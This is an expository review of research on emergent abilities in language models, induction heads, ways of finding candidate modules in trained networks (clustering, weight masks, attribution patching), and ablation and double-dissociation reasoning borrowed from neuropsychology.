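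These results prove that a jump doesn't require a sudden change in the model, but not that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that. A smooth curve can also hide a change in how the model works, since the number of wrong digits could fall steadily while a model switches from guessing digits to carrying them.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They considered this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others.

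### Training loss and random seeds

Size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on plenty of data can beat a large one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared task scores with pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

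On eight of the twelve tests Du and colleagues used, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and a set of mathematics problems in two languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold also appeared on the two exams when they used continuous metrics. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. It improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

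A threshold in loss would also produce a threshold in model size. With a fixed amount of data, loss follows L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears only below a loss of η, it appears only in models with more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) weights.

This is good evidence that some abilities start late under any reasonable metric. It's weaker evidence for a jump, because scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below the threshold. The 2.2 threshold doesn't apply to other models, since loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

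Chance also complicates the judgment, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, and researchers often train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random starts (seeds) for each size. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained one model of each size could have seen a jump or a fairly smooth curve, depending on the seeds.

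The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer. This counts against the view that better metrics will make every jump look gradual. Their results also count against treating the size at which a jump appears as the size at which the ability becomes possible. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, but some learned once they had three layers, well below the size at which most did.

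The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues randomised the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion weights), then retrained it with 80 random seeds on news text that included 10% MMLU questions. One group of models scored near zero on MMLU and the other scored 25% or more. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, most of the gap between the groups came from learning to answer in the required format. A jump like this is real, but it shouldn't be taken as a sign that a model has gained knowledge or reasoning.

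Li and Li first saw physical-reasoning tasks group together at 2.8 billion weights, and this result needs the same check. Training several models at each size would show whether the grouping depends on size or whether one run happened to turn out differently.

The dispute remains open. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites further evidence of emergence under continuous metrics, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the question more precise by separating jumps that come from the metric, transitions that depend on the finite size of models, and the formation of a new mechanism. It asks anyone who claims emergence to specify the series of models, the questions and the metric. Current models far surpass the ones in these studies, so the disagreement is about how abilities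 arrive and whether anyone can predict them.

### Induction heads: a mechanism that forms quickly

To find out whether a mechanism has formed, researchers have to look inside the model. Induction heads are the best-studied example. A transformer's attention step contains several attention heads working side by side, and each one selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If the text has contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next:

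1. In an earlier layer, a "previous token head" copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds B now also carries the information that A came before it.
2. When A appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position that carries this information and finds the one with B.
3. The head copies B from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

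The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) therefore identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Memorised phrases can't help with such a sequence.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the models suddenly became better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and then stayed there. The overall loss curve also had a bump. One-layer models, which cannot pass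 information from one head to another, showed none of these changes.

The mistakes changed as expected from the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, since something else could have produced both. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each head could mix information from the previous token into its search, which removes the need for a separate head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and larger models acquired it earlier. Switching off induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence was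 only correlational, and some of it rested on 15 snapshots of training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues later investigated why the change is so abrupt in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of handwritten characters, each with a randomly chosen label. The model had to label a final character by finding its match earlier in the sequence. It first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Its accuracy later jumped to 99.99%.

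Singh and colleagues held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three parts of the circuit, including one that copies the label to the output. Each part developed smoothly, and the researchers suggest that the interaction between the parts caused the jump. If the circuit's strength is roughly the product of its three parts' strengths, it is below 3% when each part is at 30% and reaches 73% when each is at 90%. This resembles the arithmetic of ten correct tokens, but here the multiplication happens inside the network. The loss itself drops sharply, so the scoring did not create the jump.

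*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* supports this account with an even simpler model, whose weights reduce to 19 numbers. The 2025 paper reports that three of these numbers drive the drop in loss and together form an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change, the model learned in much the same way, but slightly faster.

The training data need not change suddenly either. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the examples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when researchers hid 95% of the samples during the period when the heads normally emerge.

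The timing varies more than the early work suggested. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the induction circuit in models of about a billion weights reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens of one dataset, and after about 6 billion of another. A different change, in which attention heads start directing much of their attention to the first token, took 10 to 20 times as many tokens on the first dataset. It was sharp in one model and gradual in another trained on the same data. People who refer to "the" phase transition in attention may therefore mean different events.

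Induction heads also leave part of in-context learning unexplained. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed seven Pythia models over 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000. Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the examples, appeared at about step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Accuracy on tasks with a few examples in the prompt began to improve when the induction heads appeared and kept rising. Olsson and colleagues had seen in-context learning level off because they measured it by the difference in loss between two positions.

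### Blocking a structure during training

A stronger test of whether an ability depends on a structure is to prevent the structure from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatical relations; one might link a noun to its adjective, and another a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by how often the heads connect a word to the right grammatical partner.

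Chen and colleagues define a break in a curve f as the time t at which its slope increases most over an interval Δ, which is where [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest. The attention structure spiked at the start of a steep fall in loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, grammatical ability rose abruptly on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should prefer the grammatical version. Both breaks remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

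To control the structure, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L_BERT is the ordinary loss and γ is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
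| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the structure was suppressed, the model did worse on grammar and its sudden improvement disappeared. Chen and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and they accept that it represented some grammar in other ways. It was also worse at predicting words and at other language tasks, so part of the damage may not be specific to grammar.

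Promoting the structure did not improve the models' grammar, and ordinary models with more of it were not reliably more capable. Suppressing it briefly at the start of training helped a little, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another useful strategy. The results support the narrower claim that BERT normally learns much of its grammar through this structure and learns less without it.

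### Evidence for a new module

A module can also form without a visible jump. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many abrupt improvements at different times add up to a smooth average. They split the loss by example, then by the direction in which the weights were moving, and grouped examples that improved together. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they could tell from the loss on individual examples when it learned each digit position, but they needed the split by direction to tell when it learned to carry. Their method detects when a skill is learned, so it does not show that carrying has its own units.

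A jump on a test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a new module. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, changes in behaviour and changes inside a model need not happen together or be equally abrupt. The case for a module needs further measurements:

- **Other scores for the same outputs.** Partial credit, the probability of the correct answer and a larger test can show whether the metric made the jump.
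- **Several seeds at each size.** These distinguish a threshold in size from one lucky or unlucky run.
- **Frequent snapshots of the inside.** For *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), researchers saved a small model every 100 steps. The heads began to match repeated patterns just before learning from one repeated passage began to affect predictions on another.
- **Intervention during training.** If researchers block the structure or make it easier to form, the ability should disappear, weaken or shift in time with it.
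- **Removal after training.** A single removal can miss a module that has backups: in the model that Singh and colleagues trained, switching off the strongest induction head cost only about one percentage point, because weaker heads could do the same work.

Induction heads score well on most of these measurements, at least in small models. Whether they are a module in the full sense depends on how much else fails when they are removed, which is harder to settle because so many tasks involve repeated patterns.

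## Finding candidate modules in a trained network

Researchers could find induction heads because they already knew what behaviour to look for. For most suspected modules, nobody has such a precise description. Researchers can instead group a network's units by their connections, the inputs they respond to or their effect on the output. They can also pick a task and look for the weights or units it depends on.

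### Grouping units by their connections

The simplest search looks for structural modularity and ignores what the network computes. It treats units as points and connections as edges, and compares different ways of dividing the points into groups. The usual score for such a grouping is modularity, or Q, which the network scientists Girvan and Newman introduced:

Q = Σ [ (share of all edges that lie inside the group) − (share of all edge ends that belong to the group)² ]

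The sum runs over the groups. The squared term is the share of edges that would fall inside a group if someone cut every edge in half and joined the halves at random.

Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges, six of them inside a triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen edge ends. Splitting the network into its triangles gives Q = 6/7 − (1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.36. Putting all six points in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0, and giving each point its own group gives about −0.17, so the split into triangles scores highest of the three. The highest possible Q is 0.5 for two equal groups and 1 − 1/g for g equal groups, so a score means little without the number of groups.

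Filan, Casper and colleagues searched trained image classifiers for such groups in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They used a related score, the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leads out of the group. A lower score means cleaner separation, and the two triangles score 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. They divided every network into 12 groups, so dividing the score by 12 gives the average share of weight that leaves a group.

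Filan and colleagues pruned many of their networks, removing 90% of the weights during the last part of training. Because a network with few connections can fall into groups by chance, they also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, which kept the sparsity and the sizes of the weights but destroyed their arrangement. The table gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group in some of the pruned networks.

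| Pruned network | Trained | Shuffled | Runs more clustered than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same, with dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Fully connected, random images it could not learn | 78% | 78% | 0 of 10 |
| Fully connected, random images it memorised | 73% | 76% | 10 of 10 |

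Dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced the clearest groups here. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet were also more clustered than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. The effect is reliable in these cases but small, since most of the connection weight still runs between groups. But the small convolutional networks were less clustered than their shuffles once pruned, and so were fully connected networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero.

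Neither gradient descent nor pruning is enough to produce the groups. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels learned nothing and were no more clustered than chance. Networks trained on only 3,000 could memorise the labels, and groups appeared. Filan and colleagues conclude that clustering is a by-product of learning. But random labels contain no separate jobs to divide up, and the groups were still about as distinct as in networks that had learned real pictures without dropout. A network can therefore have clustered wiring without a meaningful division of labour.

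Networks may still become more clustered when their task has separate parts. In another test, each image held two shrunken digits side by side. When the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, each of the five pruned networks was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions. When both digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, three of five pruned networks met that standard.

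The groups also depend on the settings of the search. The results for digits were similar with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with two groups no network was clearly more clustered than its shuffled versions. The pattern of connections left after pruning explains only part of the clustering. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, included a second test that shuffled only the non-zero weights, keeping the surviving connections in place, and the trained networks were still more clustered than the shuffled ones.

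### Grouping units by response or effect

Wiring stays the same whatever the input, so it can't show what a group of units does. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by function instead, and compared two ideas of what "function" means. On the first, two units are similar if they respond alike:

S = | average over inputs of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) |

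Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two units' activations and the barred terms are their means. On the second idea, units are similar if changing them moves the network's outputs in the same way:

S = | average over inputs of Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ) |

The sum is over the outputs y, which in a digit classifier are the scores for 0 to 9. Counting variants, Lange and colleagues had four measures of response and four of effect. For each measure, they treated the similarity of two units as the strength of an edge between them and searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

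Grouping units by what they respond to could produce different modules from grouping them by their effect on the output. Suppose unit A responds to a loop at the top of a digit and raises the score for 9. Unit B responds to the same loop but lowers the score for 1, and unit C responds to a vertical stroke and raises the score for 9. Grouping by response puts A with B, while grouping by effect puts A with C.

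Lange and colleagues found this kind of disagreement across more than 300 small digit classifiers. The response measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the effect measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Wider and deeper networks gave the same result. Training brought the families slightly closer, and they might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

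Anyone who calls a group of units a module on this evidence should therefore say which kind of similarity they mean. Removing units changes the output only through their effects, so similarity of effect should predict the result of an ablation better than similarity of response, although Lange and colleagues didn't test this. Groups based on effect should also be compared with groups from an untrained network, because much of the agreement among the effect measures was already present in networks with random weights. Agreement among the response measures appeared only with training.

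A high Q can also come from redundant units. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than any other setting they tried, especially in the response measures. Units had become near-copies, perhaps so that one could supply the information when another was switched off. Copies respond alike, so they form tight groups even if the network has not divided its work. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made the wiring more clustered in the networks that Filan and colleagues studied.

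### Learning which weights a task needs

The methods so far find groups first and leave someone to work out what they do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started with a task and searched for the weights that perform it. They worked with weights because several functions can share a unit while using different weights to reach it, much as several messages can use the same wire. Their method learns a mask, which is a list of weights to keep:

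1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 90%.
3. Draw a random set of weights to keep, set the others to zero, and measure the loss on one part of the task, such as addition.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the probabilities, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 50%.

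A mask can only keep or remove each weight, because rescaling weights could give the network a function it had not learned. A penalty removes weights that the chosen task doesn't need.

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The two operations shared input and output units. Their masks overlapped most in the first and last layers and least in the middle, which suggests some specialisation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When an ordinary feed-forward network had only its addition weights left, it tended to add even when the task was multiplication. An LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

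The next experiment tested whether a network reuses a skill. The network had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. One set of weights could have handled both sums, and the researchers presented the pairs to the feed-forward network one at a time to make this sharing possible. They then trained a mask for each pair and also inverted each mask to remove exactly the weights it keeps.

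| Weights kept | Feed-forward: first pair | Feed-forward: second pair | LSTM: first pair | LSTM: second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for the first pair | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The masks for the second pair produced nearly the reverse pattern, so the networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. This is a double dissociation between two copies of one skill. Someone who saw only the damage could easily conclude that the network had separate parts for different kinds of job, but the copies differ only in where their inputs and outputs are.

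Csordás and colleagues think reuse is hard to learn because the same weights have to carry data to the right place and transform it. They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The networks had trained on every kind of command, but when the researchers learned masks from a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own, the masks removed weights that the networks needed to combine "jump" with other words. A network with a general rule for "twice" should not need special weights for each verb. These networks were small, however, and Han and colleagues found that related tasks do share units in much larger language models.

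Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. When they trained a mask on pictures of every class but one, accuracy on the omitted class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network misclassified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds.

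A mask can show that certain weights are enough for a task, and its inverse can show whether the rest of the network works without them. The inverse test gives a clear result only if the two tasks use entirely separate weights. The search may also create the ability it is meant to find, because a mask can pick out a high-performing subnetwork even from random weights, as Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. When they compared trained networks with an untrained control, masks did substantially better on the trained ones.

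### Attribution patching

Training a mask for every task would take a lot of computation in a large language model, so researchers often estimate each unit's importance instead. They start with minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. For example, Han and colleagues paired "86 + 15" with "86 + 16", which changes the answer from 101 to 102 but keeps the length and format the same.

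The direct test is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the second prompt, replace one unit's activation with its value from the first, and measure how far the output moves towards the first answer. They need a separate run for every unit, and large models have millions. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients:

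score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative changes as the unit's activation rises. Suppose a unit's activation is 2.0 for "86 + 15" and 0.5 for "86 + 16", and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so restoring the activation to 2.0 should raise the preference for 101 over 102 by about 0.6. A unit whose activation changes just as much but has a gradient of zero scores zero.

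A unit with the same activation on both prompts of a minimal pair scores zero. This excludes units that respond to any text, but it also means that the choice of pair determines what the search can find. A unit that detects addition problems might be essential to the task and still score zero when both prompts are addition problems. Changing the plus sign to a minus in one prompt could reveal it.

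The score is an estimate because it assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two activations. If the gradient in the example falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.1 as the activation rises from 0.5 to 2.0, its average is 0.25, and the real effect is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 rather than 0.6. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later refinement that uses gradients from several points between the two activations. Scores for single units can also be too low when many units share a job, which is a reason to look for subspaces as well.

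Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects of real interventions in models of up to 9 billion weights. They examined the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too low by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network reacted to the change. The curve of the unit's own activation function was almost useless for predicting the error.

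Zhang and Wang propose screening everything with attribution patching, flagging doubtful scores and correcting only those. The correction adds the next term of the approximation:

effect ≈ gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Here δ is the change in activation, and curvature is how fast the gradient itself changes. A score is doubtful if the second term is large compared with the first. In one test, correcting only the components with doubtful scores gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The correction can increase the error when δ is large. For one model and task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and only splitting the change into five smaller steps brought it down to 18%.

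Attribution patching is still good at producing a shortlist. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used it to score connections between parts of a model and found that, on average, it recovered known circuits better than existing automated methods, including ones that made real interventions. Han and colleagues searched models with 24 to 123 billion weights, much larger than those Zhang and Wang checked. Han and colleagues' scores could therefore contain errors of unknown size, and their ablations are the stronger evidence.

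### Whether separate wiring produces separate functions

Wiring is often easier to map than function, especially in brains, so it would be useful if wiring revealed function. Béna and Goodman tested whether it does by building networks whose structural modularity they could set exactly. Each network had two modules, and each module received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise.

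The task suits a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit for odd or even. The units within each module were fully connected, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. For this layout, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which rises from 0 when every connection exists (p = 1) to 0.5 when the modules are separate (p = 0).

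In the 2021 experiments, each module had 100 units. By two of the three measures of specialisation, modules began to specialise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them were present. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose earlier but stayed fairly low until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35, close to the value for the two triangles, could therefore show little or no specialisation on any of the three measures.

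Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the test with modules of 25 units and a partly different set of measures:

- **Probing.** A small network learns to read each digit from one module's activations.
- **Ablation.** A single readout learns to name both digits from the two modules together, and the researchers then blank out one module to see which digit suffers.
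- **Correlation.** The researchers keep one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how much a module's activity stays the same.

Each measure compares a module's link to one digit with its link to the other, after adjusting for chance. Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit with 90% accuracy and the other digit with 70%. Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the adjusted scores are 0.89 and 0.67. The module's specialisation is the difference, only 0.22, because the probe can read the other digit nearly as well.

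All three measures gave the same result as before: specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum. Modules specialised less when both received both digits or when one digit helped to predict the other, and more when units and connections were scarce.

Specialisation also changed while a network was working on a single pair of digits. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange information. A probe could therefore find that both modules were specialised at one step but not at the next. Béna and Goodman conclude that specialisation is better understood as varying over time than as a fixed property of a module.

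These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman chose the module boundaries in advance. They acknowledge that their measures would have missed a specialised set of units spread across both modules, and that Q may not be the best measure of structure. Still, moderate separation failed to produce specialisation even though the task strongly favoured it. At a Q of 0.35, only about 15% of the connections ran between the modules. In the digit networks that Filan and colleagues clustered, 70% or more of the weight ran between groups. Dividing a network into twelve groups rather than two naturally puts more weight between groups, but those networks are still far less separated than Béna and Goodman's had to be for specialisation to appear, so their clusters are weak evidence of separate functions.

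### Matching the claim to the method

| Claim about a trained network | Method that could support it | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Its connections fall into groups | Clustering by weights | Comparison with shuffled and untrained networks |
| These units respond to the same things | Clustering by response | A check that they aren't just copies |
| These units influence the output in the same way | Clustering by effect | An untrained control |
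| These weights are enough for this task | A learned mask | The same search on random weights |
| Other tasks can do without these weights | An inverted mask | Tests on those other tasks |
| Two tasks reuse the same weights | Overlap between their masks | Evidence that the overlap isn't only in shared input and output layers |
| These units probably matter most for this task | Attribution patching | Real interventions on the highest-scoring units |
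| Two separately wired parts do different jobs | Probing and ablating each part | The same tests for both jobs, at more than one moment |

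## Testing a candidate by removing it

Clustering, masks and attribution patching produce candidate modules. To find out whether a task depends on a candidate, researchers remove it (called ablation or lesioning) and measure what the network can still do. The method and most of the arguments about what it proves come from the study of brain injury.

### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is damage that harms one task much more than another. It is weak evidence for a module, because the harmed task may just be more fragile. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but has trouble running. Walking also needs the knee, but strains it less.

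*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a stronger test, which the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed in 1955. One patient does badly on task A but normally on task B, while a second patient, with damage somewhere else, shows the reverse. If A were just the more fragile task, the second patient should have done badly on it too. The classic example concerns reading. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) reports that a patient known as KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Some psychologists concluded that people have separate modules for known words and for pronunciation rules.

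The same reasoning applies to a network. These scores are invented:

| Condition | Task A | Task B | What someone could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% | The network has learned both tasks, perhaps with the same parts |
| Lesion 1 | 40% | 85% | Task A needs these units more than B does, or A is easier to disrupt |
| Lesion 2 | 80% | 45% | Together with lesion 1: the tasks depend on different units to different degrees, and fragility alone can't explain it |
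| Random lesion of the same size | 82% | 80% | Losing this many units costs about 10 points wherever they are |

The random lesion separates the effect of which units are removed from the effect of how many. Lesion 1 lowers the score on task A by 50 points and the random lesion lowers it by 8, so about 42 points of the drop come from the choice of units. One random lesion isn't enough, because some happen to damage one task more than the other. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) built a network with a single mechanism that still produced apparent double dissociations, which they explain as the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who makes hundreds of random lesions can see the whole curve and check whether the candidate falls outside it.

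The table also doesn't show whether task A depends on units outside the candidate or whether the candidate serves only task A, two questions that Teuber distinguished. The researcher can't answer the second question without testing more tasks, since lesion 1 might also ruin tasks C and D.

### Choosing what to put in its place

A network can't run with a hole in it, so every ablation replaces the old activations with something.

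| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the unit contributes, including any constant | Zero may be a value that the unit never takes |
| The unit's average | Variation from one input to the next | The average may never occur, and an average taken over one task still carries the information that this is the task |
| The activation from another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | The mixture may never occur, and anything the inputs share stays in place |

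Suppose a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, and a later unit multiplies it by 2, normally getting a value between 8 and 12. Setting the first unit to zero cuts this value to 0, far outside anything that occurred in training, and the later unit may stop working even for tasks that never used the first unit's information. Replacing the activation with its average of 5 avoids this problem. But if a unit's activation is always either 0 or 10, the average never occurs in normal use, while zero does.

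Han and colleagues replaced units' activations with activations from another input. Each value is then one that the unit really takes, but the combination may be one that no real input would produce, such as when some units respond to "86 + 15" and others to "86 + 16". If a lesion has the same effect with two or three kinds of replacement, the effect is much less likely to come from the replacement itself.

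### How much to remove

A lesion that is too small can miss a real dependence. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which update the same units over many time steps, to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy display, depending on a cue. They then found the single direction in each network's activity that best tracked the motion. This direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point because the network could use other directions. A probe would have found the motion information in that direction without showing that the network could do without it.

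Large lesions also raise the problem of fragility. Davies quotes Karl Lashley's 1930 report that rats became much worse at a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but could lose as much as 50% without getting worse at a simpler maze. A researcher who removed 30% would have found a clean single dissociation between two skills that probably use much the same tissue.

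Different amounts of damage can even imitate a double dissociation. Suppose a mild lesion leaves scores of 80% on task A and 60% on task B, while a severe one leaves 20% and 40%. Task A scores higher than B after the mild lesion and lower after the severe one. But the mild lesion leaves higher scores on both tasks, so the pattern could come from a single resource that A and B use up at different rates. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact and warns against inferring modules from it. To guard against it, researchers can require that each lesion leave a higher score on one task than the other lesion does, as in the table of invented scores, and repeat the test at several lesion sizes.

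### Compensation and keep-only tests

Neuropsychologists have to assume that an injured brain doesn't reorganise itself, and that two patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries. With artificial networks, researchers can instead freeze the weights, so that nothing relearns, and make every lesion in a copy of the same network.

Other parts can still take over immediately, as the weaker induction heads did in the model that Singh and colleagues trained. This hides the importance of the removed part. It can also produce a false double dissociation. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) illustrates this with writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, which both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it, while someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but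 can't reach the fruit. The tasks use the same parts and differ only in which part has a substitute. Researchers can check for substitutes by removing the suspected ones together with the candidate.

Researchers can also keep only the candidate and remove everything else, as Csordás and colleagues did with their masks, to test whether it can do the task alone. Failure is hard to interpret, because removing most of a network creates far more unnatural activity than removing a small part. Success doesn't show that the intact network relies on the candidate, since another set of units might do the task equally well.

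In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues identified a group of directions for each judgement and then removed everything else. Accuracy fell from 87% to about 72% on both judgements, where chance is 50%. The two groups therefore carried a good part of each skill, but normal accuracy also required the rest of the network.

### A double dissociation without separable parts

The main objection to the whole method is that a double dissociation can occur in a network with no separate part for either task. The best-known case is a model of reading. In *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), Plaut and Shallice trained a network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". It worked in three stages:

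1. Units for the letters activated a layer of intermediate units, which activated some of 98 units for features of meaning, such as "made of metal" or "has duration".
2. A loop of "clean-up" units took the pattern of features, corrected it towards the meaning of a known word, and sent it back.
3. A second network turned the meaning into sounds.

Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections from one place at a time, making 50 lesions of each size in each place. Some of the average scores were:

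| Connections removed | Share removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 53% | 25% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 20% | 79% | 79% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Meaning to clean-up units | 70% | 28% | 43% |

The first and last rows form a double dissociation rather than a resource artefact, because concrete words are read better after one lesion and abstract words are read better after the other. Real patients show both patterns. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones.

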